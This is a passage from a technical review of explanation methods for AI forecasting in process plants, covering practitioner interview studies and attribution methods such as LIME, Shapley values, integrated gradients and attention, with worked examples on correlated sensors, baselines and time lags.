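None of the Infineon engineers asked for attributions (scores for how much each input contributed to a forecast), and Mević and Krivić conclude that current methods do not match what practitioners need. The evidence for this is thin. The interviews lasted about 15 minutes, and AI played almost no part in the engineers' daily work, so they were describing what they might want from an unfamiliar tool. Someone who has never seen an attribution is unlikely to ask for one. A good ranking of inputs could also partly meet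 the request for help in finding an error. Each group had only two people, so the differences between groups may reflect individual preferences.

All four engineers interviewed considered explanations essential, but the interviewer had asked them directly whether they would like to know how AI systems make decisions, which is a leading question. They also wanted proof of performance and did not regard explanations as a substitute for it. One proposed running the AI in parallel with existing procedures and comparing the results, and another mentioned several years of correct predictions.

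Together, the REHAU and Infineon studies include five current process engineers, none of whom worked in steel, pulp, chemicals or cement. Their answers can help in designing a trial but cannot establish what process engineers in those industries need.

### The five theses from ABB

In 2021, Kotriwala and colleagues proposed five theses about explanations in the process industry and said that all of them needed empirical validation. Later studies have tested only parts of them.

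The first thesis is that explanations are critical for plants to adopt AI. Staff at REHAU and Infineon agreed, but none of the studies described here properly tested the thesis, which would mean comparing how long people keep using a system with and without explanations.

The second is the need for local explanations, since most users have limited time to decide about a particular prediction. This fits the evidence from operators well, but it describes process engineers less well, since some of them also want to understand the model as a whole.

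The third thesis, that the type of explanation is key, has been tested most directly. Kotriwala and colleagues knew of only one publication that had measured how long people take to understand an explanation. In the 2024 evaluation, 14 operators from copper flotation and pulp making tried a dashboard, and the researchers concluded that importance scores alone were not enough. For safety reasons, the operators used it in a room away from the running process, so they did not face the time pressure of a real shift.

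The fourth is that explanations should adapt to the user and the situation, for example by starting simply and offering more detail on request. The operators' varied strategies make this plausible, but the Swedish researchers did not compare an adaptive explanation with a fixed one. REHAU's process engineer warned that if every operator has a personal display, a supervisor or engineer who comes to help must first make sense of it.

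The last thesis gives domain experts a central role, with tools to correct the model and keep control of it. Operators in the 2024 evaluation wanted an easy way to give feedback and learn what effect it had. The evaluation did not measure whether their corrections improve the forecasts.

ABB employees also led both Swedish studies, so independent tests would be valuable.

### From needs to explanations

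The EXPLAIN Project recommends turning each requirement into a question that a user might ask, because this makes it easier to choose a suitable method. The table does this for the needs above. Answering the question in its last row may require data that the forecasting model doesn't use, such as records of maintenance or product changes.

| Question | Main source of the need | Explanation that tries to answer it |
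|---|---|---|
| Which sensors? | Schockaert and colleagues; the ten operators' first search | Attribution: a score for each input |
| When? | Schockaert and colleagues | A score for each input at each time step, or attention weights |
| How sure? | EXPLAIN Project; Infineon's development engineers | A prediction interval, with a warning if the current situation is unlike the training data |
| Has this happened before? | The ten operators' second search | Similar past episodes, with the actions taken and their results |
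| What if we act? | The ten operators; Infineon's development engineers | A forecast for a proposed change, or a counterfactual: an altered input for which the model would give a different, specified forecast |
| What has changed, and where should I look? | Infineon's daily-production engineers | Maintenance and product records beside the forecast, with fault diagnosis |

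## Which sensors: dividing a forecast among its inputs

Most attribution methods divide the difference between a forecast and the model's usual forecast among the sensors. If a blast-furnace model forecasts 1,480 °C and its usual forecast is 1,505 °C, each sensor's score is its share of the 25-degree difference.

A sensor's score can measure sensitivity or contribution, which are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is how much the forecast changes when the reading changes slightly. Contribution is how much of the forecast's current difference from normal comes from that reading, which is what an engineer wants to know when asking why tonight's forecast is unusual. If the forecast rises by 2 degrees for every degree on a thermometer, the sensitivity is 2 whatever the thermometer reads. The contribution is 20 degrees when the thermometer reads 10 degrees above normal, and zero when it reads normal.

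### LIME: a simple model fitted around one forecast

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs no access to the inside of the forecasting model f, only the ability to run it. The idea is that a complicated function may be nearly linear over a small region. To explain the forecast for the present input x, the software:

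1. makes several thousand altered copies of x, each with some of the readings changed;
2. runs the model on each copy z and records the forecast f(z);
3. gives each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance;
4. fits a linear model g, with only a few inputs, that makes the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

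The coefficients of g are the explanation. Ribeiro and his co-authors tested LIME mainly on text and images, where altering the input means deleting a word or greying out a patch, so each coefficient is the contribution of that word or patch. With sensor data, the software can add random noise to the readings, and each coefficient is then a slope, or sensitivity. The user sets the number of inputs in g and can easily keep to a limit such as the three or four parameters that REHAU's staff recommended for operators.

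There is no obvious right value for σ. A small neighbourhood picks up minor wiggles in the model, and a large one averages over regions where the model behaves differently. Because the copies are random, two runs can also give different scores for the same forecast. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, warn that LIME's explanation can change drastically from one time step to the next even when the model is stable. If f is strongly curved even close to x, no linear model will fit it, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that a newer variant fits better than LIME, but its tests include small medical and wine datasets, not plant data.

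### Shapley values: what changes when a sensor is removed

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings fairly among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it popular in machine learning under the name SHAP. The players are the sensors, and the winnings are the difference between this forecast and the average one. The score of sensor i is

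φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of sensors, v(S) is the forecast when only the readings in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out sensor i. The second bracket is the change in the forecast when sensor i joins the set. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. In other words, the calculation adds the sensors one at a time, notes how far the forecast moves when sensor i arrives, and averages this over every order of arrival.

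The scores add up exactly to the difference between the forecast and the average forecast, whereas LIME's may not. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive scores have this property and two others: a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes in a way that raises its contribution or leaves it unchanged.

That proof takes v as given, and v is where the trouble starts. A network trained on 27 series cannot run on 26, so "removing" a sensor means replacing its readings with something else. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three choices:

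- a fixed reference value, such as the sensor's average;
- readings drawn from past data without regard to what the remaining sensors show (the marginal version);
- readings that would be expected given what the remaining sensors show (the conditional version).

The marginal and conditional versions agree only when the sensors are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then assumed independence to make the calculation manageable. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP default to the marginal version. An engineer who keeps the default settings in such a tool is therefore using the marginal version, probably without knowing it.

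The calculation also takes a lot of computing time. POSCO's 27 series form about 134 million different sets, and its 648 separate readings form about 10¹⁹⁵. In practice, programs estimate the scores from a sample of sets. Kernel SHAP does this with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, using weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to make the regression return Shapley values.

### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes from a baseline

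Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a cheaper method for models with usable gradients, which include neural networks. A gradient is the slope of the forecast with respect to each input. The score of input i is

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the present input and x′ is a baseline input chosen for comparison. The software starts at the baseline and moves all the readings towards their present values in small equal steps. At each step it records the slope for input i. It then multiplies the average slope by the total change in that input. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and his co-authors find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of this difference, and they advise checking it each time.

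The slope at x alone misses inputs whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a forecast rises as a steam valve opens to 60% and stays flat beyond that. With the valve at 80%, the slope is zero, even though the open valve is why the forecast is high. Integrated gradients captures the rise because the path from a closed valve to 80% passes through it.

The usual baseline for an image is a black picture, but setting every sensor reading to zero doesn't give a neutral baseline for a plant. Those readings would mean the plant is shut down, and the model has probably never been trained on such data. In *An explainable artificial intelligence based approach for interpretation of fault classification results*, Bhakte, Pakkiriswamy and Srinivasan (2022) used the process's normal state as the baseline to explain a network that classifies faults in the simulated Tennessee Eastman process. The scores then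 explain why the current state looks different from normal operation, which is close to what an operator wants to know.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero for both inputs and current values of 1 and 3. A burner whose output is limited by the scarcer of fuel and air behaves this way. Integrated gradients assigns the whole result to the scarcer input, x₁. Shapley values give each input half, because neither can produce anything without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

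### Two thermometers that always agree

Plants often measure the same thing twice, and duplicate sensors show the difference between marginal and conditional scores. Suppose a model's forecast rises by 2 degrees for every degree that thermometer T1 reads above its baseline. A second thermometer, T2, sits next to T1 and has always agreed with it, but the model does not use T2. Tonight both read 10 degrees above baseline, so the forecast is 20 degrees higher than usual.

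With no readings known, the change is 0, and with both known it is 20. It is also 20 if only T1 is known. The dispute is about what to assume when only T2 is known. If T1 varies independently, its average deviation is zero and so is the change in the forecast. The Shapley values are then

T1: ½(20 − 0) + ½(20 − 0) = 20
T2: ½(0 − 0) + ½(20 − 20) = 0

If the software infers T1 from T2, it concludes that T1 must also be 10 degrees up, and the change is 20. Now the scores are

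T1: ½(20 − 0) + ½(20 − 20) = 10
T2: ½(20 − 0) + ½(20 − 20) = 10

Integrated gradients gives 20 and 0, because the slope with respect to T2 is always zero. LIME finds slopes of 2 and 0 if it alters the two readings separately. If it keeps them equal, any two slopes that add up to 2 fit equally well.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use almost the same example to argue that only the marginal result is right. They point out that the inputs cause the model's output, so measuring an input's influence means changing that input and leaving the others alone. Changing T2 never changes the forecast, so by this standard a score of 10 for T2 is false.

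The case for 10 and 10 is that T2 carries the same information as T1, so someone who could see only T2 would make the same forecast. The equal split also stays the same when the model is retrained. As long as the thermometers agree, the models 2·T1, T1 + T2 and 3·T1 − T2 make identical forecasts, and training could produce any of them. Their marginal scores for T1 and T2 are 20 and 0, 10 and 10, and 30 and −10, respectively, while the conditional scores are 10 and 10 for all three. With marginal scores, an engineer could see the ranking of sensors change after a routine retraining even though neither the plant nor the forecasts had changed.

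Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional rankings depends on the purpose. They tested this on two cases. In the first, they ranked the factors behind each loan applicant's predicted risk of default and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

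An engineer deciding whether to believe the forecast is in the same position as the loan applicant. She needs to know which instrument could have misled the model. The marginal scores identify this as T1, and she can then use T2 as an independent check. If she already trusts the readings and wants to know where the plant has changed, the conditional scores are more useful because they point to the whole area around both thermometers.

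The difference becomes clearer when one thermometer fails. The table assumes that the software still infers each reading from the other using past data.

| Readings above baseline | Change in forecast | Scores if varied independently (T1, T2) | Scores if inferred (T1, T2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 = 10, T2 = 10 | 20 | 20, 0 | 10, 10 |
| T1 = 10, T2 = 0 | 20 | 20, 0 | 20, 0 |
| T1 = 0, T2 = 10 | 0 | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |

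In the last row, the conditional scores are large even though the forecast is normal and T2 cannot affect it. These scores show that the instruments disagree, but a plot of the two readings would show that more clearly. To decide which sensor to inspect before acting on a forecast, it is better to use the marginal score and then compare the sensor with neighbouring instruments.

Shapley values are not always the best way to find a faulty sensor either. Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, used mathematically optimal anomaly detectors to compare two tests of whether a particular sensor is anomalous. One test uses the sensor's Shapley value, and the other uses only the detector's score for that sensor. The tests make exactly the same errors when sensors are independent. When two sensors are very strongly correlated and one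 has a constant error added, the Shapley test is better if the correlation is positive, as with duplicate thermometers, and worse if it is negative.

### States the plant cannot reach

Duplicate thermometers are an extreme case of correlated sensors, which are normal in a plant. A pump's power rises with its flow, and one disturbance can move dozens of sensors at once. Replacing sensor values independently ignores these links, so the software may run the model with the pump off and the flow at its maximum. The model still returns a forecast, but its training data did not determine what that forecast should be.

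This can distort the scores of a model that forecasts perfectly. Suppose training had produced

f = 2·T1 + 0.1·T1·(T1 − T2)

The extra term is zero whenever the thermometers agree, so it has never affected a forecast and no accuracy test on past data could detect it. With both thermometers at 10 and absent readings set to a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 25 for T1 and −5 for T2. An engineer would read this as T2 holding the temperature down. Integrated gradients gives the same values, even though its path passes only through states where the thermometers agree, because the slope with respect to T2 measures how the forecast would change if T2 moved alone.

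*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients and SHAP gave consistent and useful insights into a deep network's decisions about a chemical process. Their agreement is only weak evidence that either method is right, because methods with a shared weakness can agree on a wrong score.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that Kernel SHAP's independence assumption can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. But they take the conditional Shapley values as the true ones. Janzing and his co-authors would call Kernel SHAP's scores correct here, because a linear model behaves the same way even for combinations of inputs that cannot occur. The objection to the independence assumption is stronger for neural networks, which may behave differently on such inputs.

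Conditional replacement keeps the inputs realistic, but it requires estimating the other sensors' readings from those of each group of sensors. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a simple method that searches the training data for the moments when the sensors still present had the most similar readings, and takes the missing readings from those moments. Other options include the software package shapr, which offers a range of estimators, and pretrained models for tabular data, which *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines. All of these depend on having similar past data. In a rare operating mode, the nearest matches may come from a different mode, and the replacement readings will then be wrong without any warning.

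Conditional scores also depend on how many sensors measure the same thing, so a heavily instrumented part of a plant can look less important than it is. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the user must decide which redundant inputs to include in the calculation, and that this choice can change the explanation. Adding a third identical thermometer to the other two lowers each one's score from 10 to 6.7. A pressure sensor with a score of 8 then ranks first, although temperature still accounts for 20 degrees.

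Sensors along a production line share credit in a similar way. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and only X3 directly influences the outcome. X1 adds no information once X3 is known, but in the paper's example it still receives a positive score, which works out to one ninth of the total. This may help an engineer trace a disturbance upstream, but it would mislead someone deciding which sensors the forecast needs.

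### Baselines under several operating modes

A baseline that suits one operating mode can be misleading in another. Suppose a plant normally runs at either 100 or 60 tonnes an hour, and the forecast rises by 0.5 degrees for each extra tonne an hour. When the plant is running normally at 60, a baseline from the faster mode gives the feed rate a score of −20 degrees, while a baseline from the slower mode gives it zero. A common default is the average of all past data, which here is 80 tonnes an hour. That baseline gives a score of −10 degrees by comparing the current feed rate with one at which the plant doesn't normally run.

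The researchers at IIT Madras who had used integrated gradients with a single normal state addressed this problem in *Enhancing Operator's Trust in AI-Based Process Monitoring Technologies* (2022). They note that earlier methods fail to give correct explanations in plants with several modes, even during normal operation, because they treat any departure from the baseline as a change. The researchers instead used a separate explainer for each mode, with its own baseline. Another program identifies the current mode from live data and selects the matching explainer. They demonstrated the system on the Tennessee Eastman process, but for fault diagnosis rather than forecasting.

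The baseline matters just as much for a forecast. The same approach should work there, but the program may pick the wrong mode, and then the sensors that differ most between the modes will dominate the explanation. During a change of grade, neither mode's baseline really applies, so an engineer might prefer to compare the present with the plant's state an hour ago. The display should always name the baseline, because a score of −20 for feed rate means little without it. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them in research papers.

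### VAE-LIME: realistic samples for a blast furnace

LIME alters the readings at random and ignores the relations between them, which are strong in a blast furnace, so it can produce impossible states. *VAE-LIME* (Schockaert, Macher and Schmitz, 2020), from Paul Wurth, addresses this problem for forecasts of hot metal temperature. It replaces the random alteration with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress each input into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the input from them. Training also arranges the compressed inputs smoothly, so that nearby points turn back into similar and plausible sets of readings.

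The team first trained the VAE on the same data as the forecasting model. To explain a forecast, VAE-LIME compresses the current input to a point and draws random points around it from a normal distribution. The VAE turns each point back into a full set of sensor readings, from which the forecasting model makes a forecast. Each sample's weight is one minus the Gower distance, a measure of difference from 0 to 1, between its compressed version and that of the current input. As in LIME, a weighted linear regression produces the scores.

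The team compared VAE-LIME with LIME on 50 forecasts, and VAE-LIME did better on all three measures: the mean squared error between the linear model and the forecasting model over the generated samples, the error at the actual input, and R², the share of the variation in the forecasts that the linear model explains. For the one forecast whose scores they show in detail, the two methods' lists of the ten most important variables only partly overlapped.

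The team wanted a better fit, but a better fit does not show that the scores are right. The comparison tested each method on its own samples, so if the VAE's samples vary less than LIME's, a straight line will fit them more easily, whatever the quality of the explanation. Realistic samples also create a new problem, because when two sensors always move together in the samples, the regression cannot determine which of them the forecasting model uses, as with the two thermometers.

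Schockaert and colleagues write that they need an absolute reference before they can offer the method to process engineers as a product. Comparing several algorithms would show only how they behave relative to one another. They planned to apply the method to an inherently readable model, such as a decision tree, but warned that success on such a simple model could lead to premature optimism. They also planned to train models that cover a single type of furnace operation and depend on a short list of known variables. Finally, they wanted to measure stability over time, since a blast furnace changes slowly and the important variables should not change abruptly from one forecast to the next.

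### Scoring groups of sensors

Much of the argument over duplicate sensors disappears if the software scores them together. With T1 and T2 as a single player, the pair gets 20 under either version of the Shapley value. In 2019, Aas and colleagues proposed adding up the scores of dependent variables. Newer methods group the inputs before scoring them, which leaves far fewer scores to calculate. Vector SHAP, which García-García and colleagues describe, treats each variable's past values as one player. For POSCO's model, that would mean 27 players instead of 648.

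In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) tested grouping on data from a small but fully working water-treatment plant where researchers had staged attacks. An LSTM used ten seconds of data from 44 sensors and actuators to estimate the probability of an attack. For each of the 21 attacks the LSTM detected in the test data, the team checked whether the attacked component had the highest score.

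| Correct top score, out of 21 attacks | Grouped beforehand (ShaTS) | Scored separately, then added up (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or actuator | 14 | 6 |
| Stage of the process | 19 | 8 |

In one attack on a valve, neither method identified the right valve, but ShaTS assigned 71% of the credit to the correct stage, compared with 39% for SHAP. A maintenance team following ShaTS would at least have gone to the right part of the plant. ShaTS also took about the same time to run when the window grew from 2 to 60 time steps, because the number of groups stayed the same.

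Part of ShaTS's advantage over SHAP may come from sampling. SHAP had to estimate 690 scores from 3,428 sampled sets, whereas ShaTS used 880 sets for each of its 44 scores. The test also assumes that the detector relied on the component under attack, but it may have reacted to effects elsewhere. ShaTS still fills in absent groups from past data without regard to the groups present. Grouping therefore prevents impossible combinations within a group but not between groups, so closely linked sensors need to be in the same group.

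In ShaTS, the user defines the groups. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) derives them from the data, using a statistical measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relations. It then splits each group's readings into periods, so each player is a set of related sensors over a period of time. One of the paper's four tests uses an electrical transformer with seven variables and forecasts its load an hour ahead. This test is closer to process forecasting than the water-treatment attacks are.

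To compare methods, Kim and Park replaced the readings each method ranked highest with averages and measured how much the forecast error grew. A larger increase suggests that the method had found readings the model used. On the transformer data, GroupSegment-SHAP scored 26.5, compared with 24.4 for the next-best method and 10.3 for Kernel SHAP. In a separate run, removing the grouping of sensors cut the score from 25.9 to 18.2, so the groups account for much of the gain. But replacing readings with averages creates unrealistic inputs too, and the error may grow partly for that reason. GroupSegment-SHAP also came first on artificial data with known answers, though Kim and Park acknowledge that the design of that test may favour it.

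Fixed groups have the same problem as fixed baselines when a plant changes mode, because sensors that move together in one mode may not in another. Kim and Park simulated such a shift and found that recalculating the groups for each period improved the results by only 1 to 3% and took 1.7 times as long. One set of groups per mode may be enough for a plant with a few well-known modes.

A group score narrows the search to a part of the plant. If a pair of thermometers has a high score, an engineer still needs each thermometer's marginal score to find out which one the model relies on before she sends a technician.

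## When: locating the influence in time

Process lags can differ widely along a single production line. *Discovering long term dependencies in noisy time series data using deep learning* (Kurochkin, 2020) gives the example of gold extraction, where the ore mill at the start of the line affects the yield long before staff measure it, while the adsorption equipment near the end affects it in the last few hours before measurement. Kurochkin adds that when a model predicts a failure, engineers deciding on a shutdown need to know which equipment is behaving abnormally and when the abnormal behavior began.

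To compare an explanation with a known lag, an engineer has to subtract the forecast horizon from the lag. In a blast furnace, the lag changes with how the furnace is running. If coal takes two hours to affect the iron at POSCO, the iron's temperature 50 minutes from now depends on the coal rate 70 minutes ago. If it takes three hours, the temperature 10 minutes from now depends on the rate 170 minutes ago. An explanation should therefore place the coal's influence between 70 and 170 minutes ago.

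If the explanation places the coal rate's influence in the last few minutes, the network may have learned the operators' habits in setting the rate. This can also happen if operators hold the rate steady for hours, because the reading from ten minutes ago then equals the one from two hours ago, and training can put the weight on either. Such a model forecasts well until someone changes the rate, and then it responds too early.

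### An attention model for a blast furnace

Schockaert and colleagues designed their 2020 model to give both the sensor and the time for every forecast. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional layer calculates extra series from the sensor readings, and the model adds them to its inputs.
2. An LSTM processes the window one time step at a time and produces a state h(i) at each step i.
3. An attention layer gives each past state a weight α(i). In the standard form of attention, the weights are positive and add up to 1. The model then calculates a weighted sum of the past states, v = Σ α(i) · h(i).
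4. A final layer calculates the forecast from v and the current state h(t).
5. Guided backpropagation, a gradient calculation that discards negative signals on its way back through the network, runs from each weighted state to the readings at the same time step. It shows which sensors influenced that state.

The result is a grid with a row for each sensor and a column for each time step. The weights differ from forecast to forecast because the attention layer responds to the furnace's operating state.

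The fifth step has three weaknesses. Each state accumulates information from earlier readings, so the state from an hour ago can still reflect a coal cut made an hour before that. If the attention layer gives that state a high weight, the grid will show the influence as coming from readings one hour ago instead of two. The backward calculation also stops at the state, not the forecast, so a sensor can get a high score for changing parts of the state that hardly affect the temperature. Finally, the current state contains information from the whole window and reaches the final layer without any attention weight.

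The team first tested the model on artificial data with a built-in delay of three hours. Series A changed at random, and series B followed it:

B(t) = 0.1 · A(t − 3 h)

Series C was half of B, and series D stayed at 1,450. After training on 10,000 one-minute samples, the model forecast B three hours ahead from the other series. Schockaert and colleagues report that, as they expected, the model put high attention on two earlier changes in A and little on D.

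This test is weaker than it looks because the delay and the forecast horizon are both three hours. According to the formula, B three hours from now is 0.1 · A(t), so the forecast needs only the current reading of A. Earlier changes in A add nothing, and the attention weights cover only past states. The test therefore shows that the model can distinguish A from a series that never changes, but not that it can find the right moment. A five-hour delay with the same horizon would have been a better test, because the relevant reading of A would then have been two hours old.

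For the real furnace, the team trained the model on ten months of data from 48 process variables, with a 500-minute window and a three-hour horizon. On one further month of data, its root mean square error was 12% lower than that of a plain LSTM with the same training period, window and horizon. Some of this gain may come from the convolutional layer, and better accuracy does not show that the attention weights explain the forecast. The team itself judged that the attention agrees with known relations in the furnace, and did not measure the agreement.

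### Do attention weights explain a forecast?

The dispute began with language models. *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) summarises both sides. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention weights often agree poorly with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights can give similar predictions. Serrano and Smith found that the weights are an imperfect guide to which inputs matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can still provide a plausible explanation, depending on how one defines and tests explanations. The survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) concludes only that attention weights can reflect a model's behaviour to some extent under certain circumstances.

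The finding about interchangeable weights is easy to reproduce in a slow process. The furnace's state 120 minutes ago is almost the same as its state 125 minutes ago, so moving weight from one to the other barely changes v or the forecast. This is harmless if the engineer only wants to know that the influence lies about two hours back. It would matter if the weight could move to a state an hour away with as little effect.

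Attention weights also have no sign, so an engineer can't tell from a high weight on a change in the coal rate whether the change raised or lowered the forecast. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) criticises earlier tests of attention for checking the importance of inputs but ignoring the direction of their effect.

Recent evidence from time series is mixed. *CVTA* (2026) supports using attention as an explanation. In its test, setting the weights of the three most-attended variables to zero and rescaling the rest raised the prediction error substantially and consistently. This shows that the model used those variables, but not that it used them at the times an attention map would suggest, because the test removed variables rather than time steps.

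Akamatsu and Yamanaka tested whether attention indicates timing correctly in a model that forecasts Panama's electricity demand for the next 24 hours. The model's attention covers the weather and calendar data for each of those hours, and a user might assume that the hour with the most attention explains the forecast peak. Over 31 days, the forecast peak had a median timing error of zero hours, while the attention peak was off by a median of five hours and never fell on the right hour. The attention pattern was still similar from day to day, and it almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the weather data with averages. An attention map can therefore be stable and respond to the inputs but still mislead a user about timing. However, the two peaks need not coincide even if the model uses the weather correctly, because hot weather at noon may raise demand later in the afternoon. Akamatsu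 and Yamanaka acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to cases where a user reads the map directly.

Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) report the least favourable results in *NVExplain*. They ranked past time steps by attention, replaced the top ones with averages and checked whether the forecast changed clearly more than when they replaced other steps. On exchange rates and influenza cases, attention passed this test slightly less often than a random ranking. It was somewhat better than random on data from an electrical transformer and much better on weather data.

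None of these studies used a process plant. Attention takes almost no extra work to display and can help an engineer decide which part of a trend to look at first. Before stopping production because of it, though, the engineer should check how the forecast changes when the readings in that part change.

### Scoring every sensor at every moment

Gradients can also fill in the grid. A single backward pass through the network gives the slope of the forecast with respect to each sensor reading at each time step. The result, called a saliency map, shows how sensitive the forecast is to each reading, not how much each reading contributed to it.

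Assaf and Schumann (2019), in *Explainable Deep Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, produced such maps for forecasts of solar power plant output. Their convolutional network first finds patterns in each of nine input series separately, then in all of them together. They applied grad-CAM, a method from image recognition, to both stages. Grad-CAM averages the gradients across each of the network's internal maps, adds the maps together using those averages as weights, and removes negative values. The first stage gives a grid of inputs by time, and the second gives one score per time interval for all inputs together. In one example, the network forecast very low output and the grid highlighted the hours when sunlight was weak.

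The network forecast one of six output bands, so a positive value was evidence for the chosen band. If the forecast were a temperature instead, removing negative values would hide everything that pushes the temperature down, including a cut in coal. Assaf and Schumann illustrate the method with two examples and do not test whether the highlighted hours were the ones that mattered. Akamatsu and Yamanaka cite a 2020 benchmark in which saliency methods that work well on images could fail to find the informative sensors and time steps in multivariate series.

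Shapley values measure contribution, but computing them takes many model runs when every cell is scored separately. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster with 2,184 input values. Explaining one forecast with ten random orderings, each run in both directions, and 100 background samples takes 4,368,000 model runs, or about eight minutes. With the same settings, POSCO's 648 readings would need 1.3 million runs, and a 500-minute window of 48 sensors read once a minute would need 48 million.

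Sampling also makes the scores noisy. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) explained a bank's fraud-detection model whose typical input was about 139 events. Even with one player per event, that gives 2¹³⁹ possible sets, of which they sampled 32,000. When they repeated the calculation ten times, the scores had a standard deviation 1.71 times their average. An engineer could therefore see a different moment ranked as most important each time she recomputed the same explanation.

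Neighbouring readings cause the same problem as duplicate thermometers. Replacing one minute of a temperature record may make that minute seem unimportant, because the minutes on either side carry the same information. It also creates an impossible jump in the record.

A good explanation method can't find a delay that the model has not learned. Kurochkin simulated ten sets of series with known linear delays of up to 250 time steps, trained several networks on them and searched for the few input cells each network needed to keep its forecast. The LSTM recovered none of the delays, while a stack of convolutional networks with different window lengths recovered between half and all of them. The LSTM at POSCO has an easier task, because with ten-minute averages a two-hour lag is only 12 steps. On measurements from a house, Kurochkin found that three training runs of the same convolutional network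 gave different explanation maps, so the explanation may point to a different time after retraining even if the model's accuracy has not changed.

### Windows and blocks

Scoring several time steps together reduces computation and noise. TimeSHAP does this mainly for old events. It works back from the most recent event, splitting the sequence at each step into an older and a newer part and calculating the exact Shapley value of each, which requires only four combinations of the two parts. Once the older part's score falls below a chosen tolerance, TimeSHAP groups that part's events into a single player. With the tolerance that Bento and colleagues chose, the median number of players fell from 138.5 to 14, and the relative spread between runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98. The highest tolerance they tried reduced the spread to 0.68.

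TimeSHAP scores inputs and events separately. It then scores individual input-event pairs only when both the input and the event are important, and groups the rest. This suits fraud detection, where recent events usually matter most. In a furnace, the effect of a poor ore charge may lie near the start of the window. TimeSHAP keeps this older part separate if its total score is large, but merges it into one block if the total is small. Two old changes with opposite effects, such as more coal and colder blast air, could therefore cancel out and be hidden in that block.

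Scores at the old end of a window can also be unreliable. *CNN-transformer-based model explained by SHAP and multi-head attention weights* reports that both SHAP and attention scores became erratic there, and it disregards those values. About 85% of the total SHAP magnitude lay in the ten most recent steps of a window of around 30. If a plant's longest lag is almost as long as the window, its effect will appear where the scores are least reliable.

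WindowSHAP (2023) divides the whole sequence into windows and treats each one as a player in the Shapley calculation. García-García and colleagues describe a dynamic version that uses short windows where the scores are high and long ones elsewhere. *DynSurvX* (2026) applies the same principle to predictions of the time until an event. It scores each series as a whole and then each interval within it, which is also a natural order for an engineer, who can identify the sensor first and then the time.

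Dividing each of the 27 series in POSCO's model into four one-hour blocks would give 108 players instead of 648. One-hour blocks are short enough to distinguish a coal cut made ten minutes ago from one made two hours ago. Replacing an hour of readings at once also means that the series jumps only at the edges of the block.

Researchers disagree about whether equal blocks are good enough. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of dividing series on five datasets, including hand gestures, eye movements and starlight. The number of segments mattered more than the method, and equal lengths usually did as well as or better than more elaborate methods. Kim and Park use the data to set the boundaries. For each group of related sensors, their software compares the distribution of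 readings before and after every possible cut, and keeps a cut if the difference is larger than chance would explain. On artificial data with known patterns, its highest-scoring blocks overlapped the true ones 24.4% more than those of the best competing method. Part of that advantage may come from grouping the sensors, and the Papadeas team studied classification, so neither result establishes which approach is better for plant forecasts. Equal blocks are easier to start with because every sensor then has the same time axis.

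If blocks differ in length, the display has to account for their lengths. Suppose a block of six readings scores 12 degrees and a single reading scores 5. Colouring all six cells as 12 would make each look more important than the single reading, although each contributes only 2 degrees on average. Papadeas and colleagues divide each block's score by its length, which improved the explanations in most of their tests.

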